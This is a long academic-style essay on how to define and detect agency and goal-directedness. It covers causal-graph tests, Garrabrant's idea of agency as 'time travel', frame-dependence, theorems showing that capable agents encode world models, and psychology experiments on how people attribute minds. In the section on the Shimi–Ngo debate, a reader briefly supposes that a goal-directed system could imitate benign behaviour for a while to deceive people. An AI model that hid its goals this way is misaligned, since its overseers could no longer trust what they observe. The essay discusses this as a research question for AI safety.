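Including the creation process makes the definition very broad. If days lasted twenty hours, clockmakers would cut different gears, so a clock considered together with its maker meets the definition. A spoon meets it in the same way, as does the rock in the pipe if a plumber chose it. Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider the creation process "may seem inconvenient", but they regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

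One critic asked online whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. Humans would qualify and ants probably wouldn't quite, but the author described these ideas as half-developed.

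The word "inherits" makes it easy to confuse the true claim that an adaptive process produced the reflex with the false claim that the reflex itself adapts. A doctor who taps a knee wants to know about the reflex itself. It is safer to specify which system adapts, over what period, and to what. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, do this in a later post. Their example is cold weather, to which a person can respond by putting on a coat and a species by evolving thicker fur over many generations. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how wide a range of changes it can handle.

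They also place language models high on the scale of adaptation because users can teach them things in a prompt. This qualifies the verdict on trained policies, since a program whose stored numbers no longer change can still adapt if its policy takes a long history of inputs into account. The thermostat that checks its own results likewise adapts while following one fixed rule.

How a system came about can also matter in practice. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. If the engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the model, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole adapts to the way it influences opinions. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence is goal-directed, although earlier work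 had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change people's opinions. The system might not adapt in this way if the user model came from another source.

### Compression and "time travel"

Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an improvement on the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues. The mouse makes a single yes-or-no decision, which we can't compress by describing a goal, but we can still test whether the mouse would switch to "left" if its actions had different effects.

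However, an observer who measures compression could also watch the mouse under all four settings in the table. The goal of getting the cheese would predict the best choice in every row, while "always go right" would be correct in only two. Much of the adaptation test's advantage therefore comes from the extra experiments, which either method can use. The two methods still differ over the rule "go right if p and q are both above one half or both below it". A mouse that follows this rule passes the adaptation test, but compression hardly favours either description because the rule is about as short as the goal.

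They also say that their definition closely matches one by Scott Garrabrant, who describes agency as "time travel" in *Saving Time* (2021), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Garrabrant's idea is that an agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses based on them. In that sense the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first.

Critics have objected that future outcomes can't cause present actions. If someone leaves a window open on a freezing day, the thermostat keeps the heating on even if the room never reaches 20 degrees, so the future temperature can't cause it to act. People who plan act on their present beliefs about the future, which may be wrong.

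Garrabrant's account largely accommodates this. He places an abstract model of the consequences before the choice, and the physical consequences after it. The firm forecasts its sales, then sets a price, then makes the sales. "Time travel" is then a metaphor for acting on a prediction. He wants a theory in which a rough version of an event can come causally before the detailed event. Standard causal graph theory is poorly suited to this, because when one variable summarizes another, the arrow naturally runs from the detailed variable to the summary.

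The backward arrows in the mouse's graph resemble Garrabrant's definition, but they start from general facts about the ice and the cheese, not from the particular piece of cheese that the mouse will find. The two definitions can also classify some systems differently. Evolution adapts wings to the air without forecasting anything, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test but does not model consequences as Garrabrant requires. A planner whose rules nobody can change models consequences but may never adapt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) combines the two ideas by making adaptation to a changed model of outcomes a condition of what it calls "functional agency".

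*Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, an online essay, develops Garrabrant's idea into an account of planning. A planner starts from the outcome it wants and works backwards through possible causes until it reaches something it can do. The essay compares this with perception, which also works backwards from effects to causes. Its author allows for shortcuts, such as acquiring resources before knowing exactly what they will be for, and is unsure whether the account is a real insight or a "fake framework".

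### Three programs and a wall

*Levels of Agency Demo* (2024), an interactive web page, makes such experiments easy to try. Three programs, here called A, B and C, each control a blue square on a grid with some green food. At each step, a program receives its own position and the food's and returns up, down, left or right. In the opening scene, all three squares go straight to the food, so a visitor cannot tell the programs apart.

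The visitor can then move the food. B and C follow it, but A still goes right, because all its code does is return "right". If the visitor draws a wall between the square and the food, B keeps heading for the food and C goes around. According to the page, C has much more agency than B, and such differences are often hard to see without reading the code or adding something to the environment.

The three policies were always different and agreed only on the histories that occurred in the opening scene. Moving the food changes the programs' input, while the wall changes what an action does, because "right" no longer moves the square right. The wall is therefore closer to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. Neither experiment could distinguish two programs with the same policy.

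This limitation also applies to grids small enough for a lookup table. Suppose a program can see the whole of a five-by-five grid, with itself in one cell, the food in another and each of the remaining 23 cells either open or blocked. There are 25 × 24 × 2²³ possible layouts, or about five billion. Storing one of four moves for each takes two bits, so the table needs about 1.3 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. Using this table, the program would get around any wall a visitor could draw as well as any planner, without planning. Testing it on a larger grid would reveal that it wasn't planning. Swapping the effects of "left" and "right" would too, although a planner that couldn't detect the swap would also fail.

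Going around walls doesn't guarantee that people will call something an agent, either. One commenter pointed out that Google Maps searches for routes around obstacles, yet we normally think of it as a tool. The commenter suggested that a thermostat looks more like an agent because it senses the actual room and controls a heater. A website where people typed in the temperature and read whether to turn on the heating would perform the same computation but seem much less like an agent.

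### Relative to a frame

The procedure's result can depend on which variables the researcher includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If all three variables are in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the researcher leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the researcher leaves out the readings instead. All three graphs correctly describe the same events.

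*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), inspired by Kenton and colleagues, objects that the choice of mechanism variables is arbitrary and that the procedure assumes some variables represent agents' utilities. It proposes a measure based on ordinary causal graphs without the second layer. But that measure may not carry over to situations unlike those in which it was calculated, and the adaptation test investigates such situations.

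In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to agency in general. They start from four properties of an agent, drawn largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that we can judge each property only after making a further choice. Together, these choices form a "reference frame".

| Property | What it requires | What we must choose |
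|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary separates the system from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | The action originates in the system | Which causal variables to consider |
| Normativity | The system has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal |
| Adaptivity | The system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal | Which changes in behaviour count as adaptation |

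They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, and cite Kenton and colleagues on the choice of variables. Every system fits some goal (a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock), so a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, has to exclude the meaningless goals.

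They argue that any policy can be called adaptive, because it responds to its inputs, and also fixed, because it always gives the same response to the same history. This affects the test, as the mouse example shows. If the mouse can see the cheese before it moves, it needs only the rule "go to the cheese", and changing q no longer changes its policy. We would have to reverse the ice to see the policy change.

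Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame "arbitrary", but their examples don't support so strong a claim. Having to choose doesn't make every choice equally good. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Both are facts, and a simple sum converts one into the other. Agency could be relative in this harmless way, but they have no rule for converting verdicts between frames. They describe their case as purely philosophical, leave a formal definition of frames for later, and say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate they mention is predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett.

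Their argument also doesn't show that the verdict on every system changes with the frame, and some verdicts may hold in every frame that anyone has reason to use. A co-author of *Discovering Agents* expects, without results to support it, that merging detailed variables into broader ones will usually not affect whether a model contains any agents, though it can affect how many. The paper is more cautious and says that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers agents.

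Later papers differ over how much of a problem this is. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective instead of an objective feature of the system. But a thermostat won't change its rule if the heater starts to cool the room, and its designers would have given it a different rule if the heater had worked that way. Both facts are true from any perspective, though which one we call "agency" depends on the perspective.

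*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a regress problem. If a system needs an outside agent to define its boundary, that agent needs another to define its own, and so on. The paper looks for agency in how a system initiates actions from within, and does not try to explain how a system sets its own boundary. The regress is serious only if a boundary doesn't exist until someone draws it, and cells had membranes before any biologist treated them as units.

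*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative but denies that it is "an arbitrary observer effect". Its definition requires that a system can keep itself within safe limits, behaves like a stable object, and affects something outside it through its actions. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the chosen variables and time spans, so the paper compares systems only under matching choices. The same precaution works for the two thermostats. Neither adapts to the reversed heater if we draw the boundary around the device alone, but both do if we include the programmer.

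## What good performance implies about internal structure

Two programs with the same policy get the same result on every adaptation test, even if their internals differ. Some researchers conclude that internal structure is irrelevant to whether a program is an agent. Others think that behaviour is only a symptom of what makes something an agent. If performing well enough in enough different circumstances required the internal structure of an agent, both camps would usually agree on which systems are agents, and the dispute would matter less.

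### Behaviour or structure

In an online debate, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued that a system's "goal-directedness", the property of following a goal, should depend only on its behaviour. He claimed that if we knew everything a system would do in every environment, nothing else about it could change how goal-directed it is. A giant lookup table and a machine with a little man inside would be equally goal-directed if they always acted alike. Shimi noted that AI safety researchers ask about goal-directedness because they want to know whether powerful AI systems have to pursue goals, and whether they would be safer if they didn't. Safety and usefulness depend only on what a system does, so he thought goal-directedness should too.

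Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a property can help with prediction without matching behaviour exactly. For example, knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether he will start a fight, but of two equally angry people, one may be tired and go to bed. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, though he still wanted to attribute the same goal-directedness to two systems that behave the same way.

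Ngo's best example was AlphaGo. The full program searches through possible games, while its value network, which rates positions, plays very well without searching. Someone who only watched them play would struggle to notice this difference, but knowing about it is very useful for predicting what each will do in positions nobody has seen it play. Ngo doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour and quite different thinking, except by using an infinite lookup table. He didn't want such a remote case to shape an everyday concept.

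Shimi never denied that we usually have to look inside a system to find out what it will do. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he called his earlier writing confused and claimed more modestly that researchers need to know which behaviours worry them, and that even a structural definition has to pick out structures that produce those behaviours. A reader objected that a goal-directed system could imitate any behaviour for a while to deceive people. Shimi replied that it would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. That is true of the system's complete behaviour, but people being deceived can only see what it has done so far.

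Another participant in the original debate objected to inferring "goal-directedness depends only on behaviour" from "danger depends only on behaviour". The inference would work if behaviour determined goal-directedness and goal-directedness determined danger. It is more natural to think that goals cause behaviour and behaviour causes danger, so different causes can produce the same behaviour, just as flu and malaria can both cause a fever. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds this causal idea at the core of what it calls instrumentalist accounts of goal-directedness, but questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic approaches.

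If goals are causes, we have to say what it means for an agent to have one internally. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* examines how an agent represents and uses its goal, and illustrates the difficulty with simple abstract machines. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same input. We can always convert it into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state each time and accepts the same inputs, although ten states may become as many as 1,024. This makes it unclear what it means to say that a physical machine "is" nondeterministic, and the same is true of saying that it "has" a goal.

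### The agent-like structure problem

In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, described the "agent-like structure problem". Suppose a system steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, and still succeeds when circumstances change. The problem is whether such a system must, with very high probability, contain a world model and a search process.

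Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that receives a problem or goal, returns a plan, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest. This part need not work by trying every option. The world model must also be a separate part, one that the search process can use. A proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts does not meet his standard.

Readers suggested systems that steer the world without any such structure. One is a nuclear bomb, which reliably transforms a large area. It does the same thing wherever it explodes, so the claim could exclude it by requiring a system's actions to fit its surroundings. Another is a computer that waits a day and then takes over thousands of others through a flaw in their software. This stops working once someone repairs the flaw, so the computer isn't robust, and the person who programmed it did have a world model.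 Including the programmer is similar to how Kenton and colleagues include a thermostat's designers. An ordinary thermostat isn't robust enough to count either. One reader thought the claim should cover only something like a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it.

A more serious objection is that a program might perform well without separate parts for modelling and planning. It could start with some plan, repeatedly sample possible world models, and adjust the plan to suit those that fit the evidence, without storing any of them. It should end up with the same plan as a program that first builds a world model and then searches it. But nobody reading its memory would find a world model, and its modelling and planning would be hard to separate. The reader who proposed this program noted that it would generally need more computation, and hoped for a proof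 that the most efficient version must keep the two tasks apart.

### Excluding the lookup table by its size

Good performance does not by itself imply a world model or a search. A lookup table that stores a good planner's actions performs exactly as well as the planner but, like Block's table of conversations, contains neither.

Altair and a team of six tried to state the problem precisely enough to exclude such tables. They start with a large set of programs and run each one in many environments for a certain time. They then discard every program that is longer than n bits or falls too far short of the best possible performance. They hope that only programs with the structure of an agent remain.

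Suppose a system receives one of 10 possible inputs at each of 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ complete histories, and the table needs a row for each. Rows for shorter histories bring the total to about 1.11 × 10²⁰. If every action is a yes or no, each row takes one bit, and the whole table takes about 14 million terabytes. A limit of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, excludes any such table that covers nine steps or more, since nine steps require 1,111,111,110 rows. A planner's code doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, so a planner can fit within a limit that excludes the table. But the limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program will perform well in a demanding set of environments.

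There are 2 to the power 1.11 × 10²⁰ ways to fill in the 20-step table with yes and no, but fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,000,001 programs of at most a billion bits, so very few policies meet the length limit. A short program that does well in many environments must therefore exploit something those environments have in common. It need not search a world model to do this, as the formula for Nim shows. Altair's team want the set of environments to be diverse so that such shortcuts fail, but they have not proved that only agents would then do well.

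A length limit also does little to exclude obfuscated programs, because obfuscation lengthens a program far less than turning it into a table does. If a programmer scrambles a 20,000-bit planner into two million bits, the result is still 500 times shorter than a limit of a billion bits. To exclude it, the limit would have to be close to the length of the shortest planner, and that length is uncomputable in general.

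Altair says the team has no theorem or even a conjecture, because most of the quantities involved are still undefined. They would like a formula for the least agent structure a program can have, given its length, running time and performance, but "degree of agent structure" is only a placeholder. They accept that some programs might perform perfectly with no such structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting. Wentworth warns that Rice's theorem won't settle the question, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. A convincing disproof would have to apply to environments with the regularities of the real world, such as a limit on how fast information travels.

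### An adaptable agent's policy encodes causes

Researchers have proved weaker results, in which good performance guarantees certain information instead of a certain structure. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of variables linked by cause and effect, possibly after observing some of them. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing a variable's value, or by choosing among such changes at random with set probabilities. The agent is told what the intervention was and chooses again without further training. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

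The proof works by finding the interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a forecaster scores one point for correctly predicting rain or dry weather, and we don't know the chance p of rain. We tell the forecaster that someone will force the day to be dry with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now (1 − q)p, and an ideal forecaster predicts rain as long as this is above one half. If we raise q slowly and the forecaster switches to "dry" at q = 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so we can infer that p is 0.8 even though the forecaster never stated it.

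The same method reveals causal direction. A forecaster should ignore a barometer's needle after learning that someone pushed it to "storm", but not after learning that someone seeded the clouds. Forecasters who know the same correlations but have different beliefs about causes will therefore respond differently to such news.

The theorem covers agents that choose optimally after every intervention of this kind, including random mixtures of them. We can use their choices to recover the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. This works for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as when a variable affects only how widely the payoffs vary and not their average, so no decision depends on it. The proof also assumes that the best decision isn't the same for every possible distribution of the variables, and that the decision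 doesn't affect the payoff by changing the environment. A forecaster meets the second assumption but a thermostat doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this assumption.

If the agent isn't perfect, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when that regret is small. Suppose our forecaster may lose up to 0.02 points on average. The chance of rain at the moment of switching could then be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, which puts p between 0.784 and 0.816. Weak causal links may go unnoticed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a nearly correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal choices.

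The requirement to cope with interventions on every variable is very demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who must make good decisions at once, without experimenting, after moving to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. They expect that an agent able to handle fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

### An agent with many goals

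*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent has at least two actions available. The chances of moving from one state to another stay fixed over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

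Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

| Longest goal, in steps | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
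| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.032 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still reveals a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. But if a rare event has a probability of 0.001, the error in estimating that probability from an agent with 51-step goals and a failure rate of 0.1 can reach 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing how rare the event is.

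The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one goal to the other. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to pull the lever ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and let the agent choose whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An ideal agent therefore aims for "more than r" when r is six and "at most r" when r is seven. From this switch, we can conclude that the probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74, and more pulls would narrow the range.

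Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random sequences of moves. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing in this case. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

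They also prove that agents concerned only with the next step need no such knowledge. Suppose one lever opens the door 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent of the time. An agent that wants the door open now only needs to know which lever is better, so it pulls the first lever and would do the same if the figures were 50 and 10 percent.

The 2025 proof does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to them, according to its title.

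### What "contain" means

The recovery method uses only the agent's choices when given goals, without examining its internals. It therefore extracts the same world model from a planner, an obfuscated copy of the planner, and a table that lists the planner's action for every history and goal. In the title of the 2025 paper, "contain" means only "can be extracted from the policy". Richens and colleagues say so, and add that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

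A printed tide table contains the moon's orbit in the same sense. A good mathematician could work out the moon's period from the times of high water, but the table doesn't calculate anything. The two theorems therefore don't distinguish an agent from a table, and presumably wouldn't satisfy Wentworth's rule against merely behavioural results. We could exclude the table by its size, as before, and conclude that any buildable general agent holds this information in some compressed form. The information might be in a separate model that the agent consults, or spread through the code in a way that nobody would recognise as a model.

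The theorems show that obfuscation cannot hide everything. Someone who can run a planner with goals of their choice can recover what it knows about its environment, even though scrambling the code may make it infeasible to tell from the code whether the program searches. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to recover. At about 50 either-or goals for each, 100,000 queries would be enough. An obfuscated program with a single built-in goal would reveal much less, because nobody could give it other goals.

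Richens and colleagues compare their result with the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. Under strong assumptions, that theorem shows that a regulator that makes the system as predictable as possible must choose its actions without randomness. People often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but a regulator that meets the theorem's conditions might take the same action in every state, which requires no information about its surroundings. The policies in the newer theorems, by contrast, carry information that can be checked against the real environment.

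*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, and trains language models to simulate the environments in which software agents work. This training may well help, but the theorem implies that any sufficiently capable agent already encodes the relevant information, however its designers built it, so it doesn't show that an agent needs a separate simulator. Experiments on a trained network's internals are needed to determine whether it uses this information to plan.

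### Mapping internal states to beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, assigns a belief to each of a system's internal states. When an input moves the system to a new state, that state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input, under the observer's model of how the hidden part of the world changes. The system must also take the best action for the assumed goal, given its current belief.

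One example is a machine that checks a rain gauge every evening. If the gauge is wet, the machine enters a state called Wet and hands its owner an umbrella in the morning. Otherwise it enters a state called Dry and hands over nothing. We can interpret Wet as the belief that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and Dry as the belief that it is 0.2. Under this interpretation, the machine's model is that each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8, and its goal is to provide an umbrella only on rainy days. After a wet reading, Bayes' rule requires a belief of 0.8 whatever the prior belief, and the machine is in Wet, the state we mapped to 0.8. Handing over the umbrella is then the best action, so the interpretation passes.

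Some stories fail, such as one in which the weather stays the same all week and the gauge is right 80 percent of the time. If the odds of rain start even, one wet reading should raise the chance of rain to 0.8 and a second to 0.94. But the machine is in the same state after both readings, and a map from states to beliefs can't assign both values to one state. The only maps that obey Bayes' rule under this model make the machine certain of the same weather in both of its states, which would give it no reason to act differently in them.

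Even so, many interpretations fit. The machine's actions would still be optimal if we replaced 0.8 with any probability above one half and 0.2 with any below it, and adjusted the weather model to match. We could also say that the machine believes the weather usually changes from one day to the next, so after a wet day it expects sunshine and offers a parasol to protect its owner from the sun. Its states and actions fit the umbrella and parasol interpretations equally well, because a change in the assumed beliefs can make up for a change in the assumed goal.

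We can't choose between them by looking at the machine's surroundings either. If a lawn sprinkler soaks the gauge every evening, the machine's beliefs about rain will be wrong, but it will still update them consistently, which is all Biehl and Virgo require. They consider this useful because it separates a system's beliefs about the world from what the world is like. Their definition does require exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes systems that only approximate it, which presumably include most animals and trained networks.

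Tables and obfuscated programs can also meet the definition. A table of optimal actions does if it keeps track of its input history, because we can map each history to the belief that Bayes' rule would produce after it. An obfuscated program does if its scrambled memory still determines what the original program's memory would be, because the map can decode the memory before assigning beliefs. The definition requires only that such a map exist, and good encryption might prevent any observer from ever computing it.

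### As-if agency from outward behaviour

McGregor and colleagues ask whether a system acts *as if* it were an agent, judging only by its behaviour. They represent the system as an object that gives the probability of each next action and becomes a new object of the same kind after every action and input. An observer attributes to the system an imagined environment with a success signal that the system may never see. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

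A sensible attribution should also remain usable as time passes. McGregor and colleagues prove that it does, but the attributed beliefs have to change in an unexpected way. Suppose a robot gets two attempts to open the drawer that holds a key, and receives no sign of whether it has succeeded. We attribute to it the belief that the key is in the left drawer with probability 0.6 and the right drawer with probability 0.4. It opens the left drawer and then the right, which guarantees success.

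The robot learns nothing from the first attempt, so ordinary Bayesian updating leaves the odds at 0.6 to 0.4. With those odds and one attempt left, opening the right drawer seems like a mistake, because the best choice would be the left drawer again. The robot's choice makes sense if we update its beliefs as though it knew the first attempt had failed. If the attempt succeeded, nothing it does next matters, so it can plan for the case where it failed. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because the belief depends partly on the goal.

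They show that we can also describe the same robot with a different imagined environment in which ordinary updating works, and that both descriptions give every policy the same chance of success. Two observers could therefore disagree about what the robot believes after the first drawer even if they agree on everything it does. McGregor and colleagues consider this freedom to choose a description a strength. For systems with limited memory, the updated beliefs sometimes fail to fit, and the only best policy may be one that chooses at random.

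We can interpret the umbrella machine in so many ways because we observe only its policy and have to supply both its goal and its model of the world. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent its goals. In a variant of their theorem, the agent only has to act nearly optimally according to its *own* model of the world, and we can then recover that model with the same questions, even if it is wrong. If we could ask the machine at the front door for an umbrella on rainy days and, separately, for a parasol on sunny ones, we could infer from its choices which weather it expects.

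## Experiments on how people tell agents from mechanisms

Many combinations of goals and beliefs can fit the same behaviour, but people usually settle on one within seconds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a two-and-a-half-minute film in which a circle and two triangles, one bigger than the other, move about inside a box, and asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Adleberg (2013) reports in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, a philosophy thesis from Georgia State University, that 33 of them wrote about the shapes as if they were agents. The other viewer described geometric movements and called the shapes "it" and "they", but near the end she called one of the triangles "he".

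The viewers presumably knew that triangles have no desires. Adleberg thinks the viewers' words express an inclination that people can override, and says she also immediately sees the triangles as fighting. Heider later wrote that the film looks chaotic to someone who sees only movements, and that seeing motives brings order to it.

Shapes that glide in a straight line at constant speed don't usually have this effect. Adleberg thinks this is because a single push would account for such movement, so viewers don't need an agent to explain it. But a gliding shape also shows no sign of pursuing anything. Jon Bowen, a philosopher who contributed to *AI & Agency* (2019), by Newman, Birhane and colleagues, suggests that we perceive goal-directed behaviour directly, without inferring beliefs and desires. He thinks we recognise it by its flexibility, because an agent that meets an obstacle tries another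 way. A leaf in a gusty wind would help separate the two explanations, since it moves irregularly without a visible cause but doesn't keep heading anywhere. The shapes in the film move without a visible cause and also seem to pursue goals, so the film can't show which matters more.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) treats goal inference as planning in reverse. An observer sees what someone did and uses Bayes' rule to work out which goal they were planning for. Suppose a dot steps towards the left door with probability 0.8 if it wants to reach that door, and with probability 0.4 if it wants to reach the right door. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, three such steps make the left door 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely as the right to be the goal.

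In their experiments, people watched a figure move through simple mazes and judged which of several marked places it was heading for. In the model, the figure usually took an efficient route but sometimes made mistakes, and the model's probabilities closely matched people's judgments. When people judged the goal while the figure was still moving, the version of the model that best fitted their judgments allowed the goal to change along the way. Orseau and colleagues also allowed the goal of their triangle among the balloons to change.

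However, everyone in these experiments assumed that the figure had a goal. The model explains how people choose among goals, but not how they decide that something has no goal. To explain that, the model would need a competing description, like the devices in Orseau and colleagues' calculation.

### Unpredictable gadgets and robots

According to the ignorance argument, people see agency in things they can't predict. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested a related claim. They propose that people want to understand and control their surroundings, and that treating an unpredictable thing as humanlike helps because people already know a lot about humans.

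Waytz and colleagues began with students' own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have "a mind of its own" (a correlation of 0.52). Among 63 others, malfunctions correlated with the impression that the computer had beliefs and desires (0.34). Because a faulty computer may also be older or more annoying, the researchers then ran experiments. Participants rated how much each device had a mind of its own, and in three of the four experiments below they also rated it on features such as intentions, consciousness and emotions.

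| Participants | What differed | Scale | Average rating of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 people from a university | Whether a description made a gadget unpredictable or predictable | 1 to 7 | 2.02 against 1.69 |
| 23 volunteers in a brain scanner | The same, with nearly the same gadgets | 1 to 5 | 2.73 against 1.58 |
| 55 museum visitors | Whether a robot said "yes" half the time, mostly "yes" or mostly "no" | 1 to 5 | 1.87 against 1.57 and 1.26 |
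| 63 people from a university | Whether participants predicted a robot's actions for money | 1 to 7 | 2.20 against 1.65 |

All these averages are below the midpoint of the scale. Participants mostly denied that the devices had minds, and unpredictability weakened the denial.

One of the gadgets was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. In the predictable version, owners can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they press snooze. In the unpredictable version, it does one or the other. The versions therefore differ in who decides what Clocky does as well as in how predictable it is, and participants thought they would have much less control over the unpredictable gadgets (2.85 against 5.11 out of 7). People often say that a thing has "a mind of its own" when it doesn't do as it is told, so some of the effect may come from loss of control. Waytz and colleagues also checked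 whether unpredictable gadgets simply remind people of humans, but 24 of the 39 people they asked thought predictable movement was more typical of a human.

The scanner study was meant to test whether people were speaking metaphorically. When participants judged the unpredictable gadgets, Waytz and colleagues saw more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds. They acknowledge that this region also has other functions, such as processing rewards. It was active together with other regions linked to thinking about minds, which makes their interpretation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

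Museum visitors typed ten questions of their own to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The program answered "yes" or "no" at random, in fixed proportions. Visitors attributed more of a mind to the robot that said "yes" half the time than to the one that mostly said "no". It also scored higher than the robot that mostly said "yes", but that difference was too small to be reliable.

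In the experiment with money, all participants watched the same six videos of a robot, each of which stopped before the robot finished its task. Some earned a dollar each time they correctly predicted, for example, whether it would put the dishes in the drawers or on the counter. They attributed more of a mind to the robot than people who only watched. But they also tended to rate its efficiency and other ordinary qualities higher, and the difference for mind was not significantly larger, so the payment may have made them rate the robot more generously in general.

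Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, similarly suggest that people take the intentional stance to explain a robot's behaviour especially when it departs from social norms. But unexpected behaviour is different from complicated machinery, and none of these experiments compared two devices that behave identically but differ in how complicated they are inside. They therefore don't show whether people would take the scrambled thermostat for an agent, although its steady behaviour gives people little reason to.

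### Does a mechanical explanation make the agent disappear?

Adleberg argues that people who understand something as a mechanism are unlikely to see it as an agent, and so are unlikely to think it conscious. She takes the link between agency and consciousness from the AGENCY model of Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (2011). In this model, simple cues such as eyes, movement and behaviour with no obvious physical cause are enough to make us see something as an agent, which then inclines us to attribute feelings and other simple conscious states to it. The model predicts that we have no such inclination towards things we don't see as agents.

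Arico and colleagues showed people 120 pairings of a thing with a property, such as an insect with "feels pain", and gave them two seconds to accept or reject each one. People accepted pain, anger or happiness for insects in 70 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for plants and 6 percent for vehicles and moving natural objects. They also took longer to reject these feelings for insects than for vehicles, as we would expect if they had to override an inclination to accept them. The result fits the model, but insects differ from cars in many ways, and people may just have learned that animals feel pain. The experiment also didn't vary whether people knew how the things worked.

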